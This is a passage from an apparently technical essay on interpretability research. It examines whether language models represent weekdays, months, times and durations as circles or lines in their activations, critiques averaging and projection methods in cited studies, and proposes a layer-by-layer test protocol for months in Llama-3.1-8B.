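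If we subtracted the common shift, the activations would still form a clump for each day, so the estimate would describe the remainder $e_{d,c}$ and wouldn't fall to one. Gupta and colleagues measured this remainder only within the plane, so its size in the other directions is unknown.

### Averaging by answer

Averaging activations can reveal a circle or create one, depending on which activations are averaged. At the last token of a weekday question, the activation depends on the starting day, the interval and the answer. Single activations at that token in Mistral showed no obvious circle for the answer until Engels and colleagues subtracted the effects of the starting day and the interval.

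Wurgaft and colleagues averaged all questions with the same answer, which does much the same thing if the questions are balanced. With seven starting days and seven intervals, each answer occurs once with every starting day and once with every interval. Any separate effect of either input therefore adds the same amount to all seven averages and doesn't change the differences between them.

The 84 month questions were not balanced in this way, because each of the twelve months was paired with only seven intervals. If these ran from one to seven months, every question with the answer June started from a month between November and May. The average of seven neighbouring points on a twelve-month circle lies 0.53 radii from its centre. So even if a model represented only the starting month, averaging its representations over questions with the same answer would still give a circle in calendar order,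 about half the original size.

Steering along the month curve changed the answers in the expected order, so the curve probably reflects more than the starting months. The starting months may still contribute to its shape, and using all twelve intervals would remove that possibility.

### When the prompt redefines the words

A long enough prompt can rearrange a model's representations of familiar words. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid or a ring. They didn't show Llama-3.1-8B the layout, but gave it a long sequence of words that moved from neighbour to neighbour on the grid, or listed neighbouring pairs from the ring.

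When each word's activations were averaged over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted with PCA, the averages took on the layout of the grid or ring as the sequence grew longer. "Apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26 because of their positions on the ring.

The researchers measured the change with the Dirichlet energy,

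$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours in the layout and 0 if they aren't. A low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. It would also be zero if all the words had the same activation, so the researchers repeated the test after standardising the activations and got similar but noisier results. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming a valid next word.

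A ring needs one coordinate and a grid needs two, so the sequence determines the measured dimension of such words. It also affects the spacing, and the middle of the grid came out wider than the edges because a random walk visits the middle more often.

When Park and colleagues put the seven weekdays on a ring in a new order, the first two components still showed the calendar ring. The new ring appeared in components three and four, and the model learned to follow it.

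The theory based on word statistics predicts that the calendar ring ripples, which would give it a second pair of components in which days three apart are neighbours. If the new order also put those days next to each other, components three and four could look like the new ring even before the model had read that order. Repeating the test with several new orders would settle this.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduces the main rearrangement but reports that models often can't use the new arrangement flexibly. For some combinations of model and layout, the arrangement formed early and then got worse as the context grew. Experiments of this kind should therefore report the context length as well as the layer.

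### The range of values and the projection

The shape can also change with the range of values in the prompts. In the earlier examples, GPT-J's number representations jump at 100, and Llama 3.1 70B's representations form a stack of rings for longer intervals.

The spacing of the values has a less obvious effect. Tiblias and colleagues found that a logarithmic line fitted durations best, with a day and a week about as far apart as a week and a month. But 20 of their 38 durations were four weeks or shorter, and these would all fall in the first 2% of an evenly spaced line up to the longest duration, four years, so a model that separates them at all will fit a logarithmic line better. The researchers say the result could be an artefact of their data, and evenly spaced durations would be a better test.

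A projection with too few dimensions can also rule out a hypothesis. Tiblias and colleagues used three dimensions, which can hold four seasons all the same distance apart but not seven weekdays, so the comparison would unfairly favor a circle of weekdays over seven separate states. When they varied the projection from two to ten dimensions, only the score for separate clusters changed much.

A plane's share of the variance depends on the data given to the PCA. In the clock-time sentences, the weekday plane held 25% of the variance of single activations. Averaging over the hours first would have made that share much larger, because it would have removed most of the variation due to the hour.

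### What stays the same across models

Tiblias and colleagues compared candidate shapes on resampled data in seven models, four tuned to follow instructions and three not. The table gives the shape that most often scored best at the end of the prompt.

| Quantity and question | Best shape | Models that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Dates: who was first? | Circle | 7 of 7 |
| Dates: who fits the season? | Separate clusters | 7 of 7 |
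| Times: who was last? | Circle | 7 of 7 |
| Times: who fits the part of the day? | Separate clusters | 7 of 7 |
| Durations: whose event ends first? | Logarithmic line | 7 of 7 |
| Frequencies: who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 7 of 7 |
| Historical events: who is oldest? | Semicircle | 5 of 7 |

Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters also gave similar shapes, so changing the model made less difference than changing the question, at least for these quantities.

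Part of this agreement could come from the circle's built-in advantage. For times of day, the circle scored below 1.66 in all seven models. Equally distant times would score 1.66, so the circle is probably not there, despite the agreement across models. The agreement is more convincing for dates, where the circle scored above 1.66 in every model.

The best layer was less stable. For the prompts with a date and a duration, the best fit came at layer 20 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama, but at layer 2 in the Qwen and Gemma models. Comparing all three at the same layer would have given at least one of them a worse fit than its best.

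### A protocol for the months

These problems suggest a fuller test than a plot of centroids. Months are a better choice than weekdays because their order is less likely to appear by chance. If a researcher searched 32 independent layers for calendar order, it would appear by chance in at least one layer in about 9% of searches for weekdays, but in only about one in 620,000 for months. Real layers resemble one another, so these figures overstate the effect of searching many layers.

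A test on Llama-3.1-8B could go as follows:

1. Record the residual stream at every layer, both at the month's own token and at the end of the prompt. Report all the layers, including those without a circle.
2. Write 40 templates that differ in topic, length and wording, and put all twelve months into each. Publish them, and say whether the analysis leaves out prompts that the model answered wrongly.
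3. Average each month over 20 of the templates. Report the variance share of all eleven possible components, and how much of the variance among single activations lies between months. Give the results with and without the ambiguous "May".
4. Check the order in the plane of the first two components. Then fit a circular probe to eleven months at a time and see whether the missing month falls into the right gap.
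5. Shuffle the twelve labels, keeping all the prompts for one month together, and refit the probe each time. Calendar order should beat nearly all of the scrambled orders, on left-out months as well as on those used for fitting.
6. Run the same analysis on twelve words with no natural order, such as first names, in equally varied templates. This shows how large a share of variance the top two components take when there is no circle to find.
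7. Project the other 20 templates onto the plane from step 3. Report the scatter within each month before and after subtracting each template's average, as a fraction of the distance between neighbouring months.
8. Repeat step 7 with several thousand web excerpts that end in a month, replacing the month with each of the other eleven.
9. Write a different month into the plane, at the layer where it was fitted and at neighbouring layers, and compare the effect with replacing the whole activation.

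"Low-dimensional" covers several claims, and different results would count against each.

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The months lie close to a plane | The top two components hold little more than 18% of the variance, the share for equally distant months, or no more than they do for first names |
| One cyclic coordinate locates a month | Left-out months fall into the wrong gaps, or scrambled orders fit as well as the calendar |
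| The arrangement doesn't depend on the templates | The order breaks down in new templates or web text, even after subtracting the common shift |
| The model uses this plane | Writing a new month into the plane has little effect at a layer where replacing the whole activation changes the answer |

A result can refute the claim that the months lie in a plane without refuting the claim that a single angle locates each one. In the earlier example where similarity halves with every month of separation, a single angle locates each month, but the months are far from flat. The first two components hold only 44% of the variance, and the participation ratio is 7.3 out of a possible 11.

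The second claim would also fail if the remaining scatter followed a pattern. Suppose that, once the common shift was subtracted, a month's representation always moved towards the centre when the sentence expressed uncertainty about the date. Its position would then depend on both the month and the degree of certainty, so the representation would need two coordinates even if the twelve centroids formed a perfect circle.
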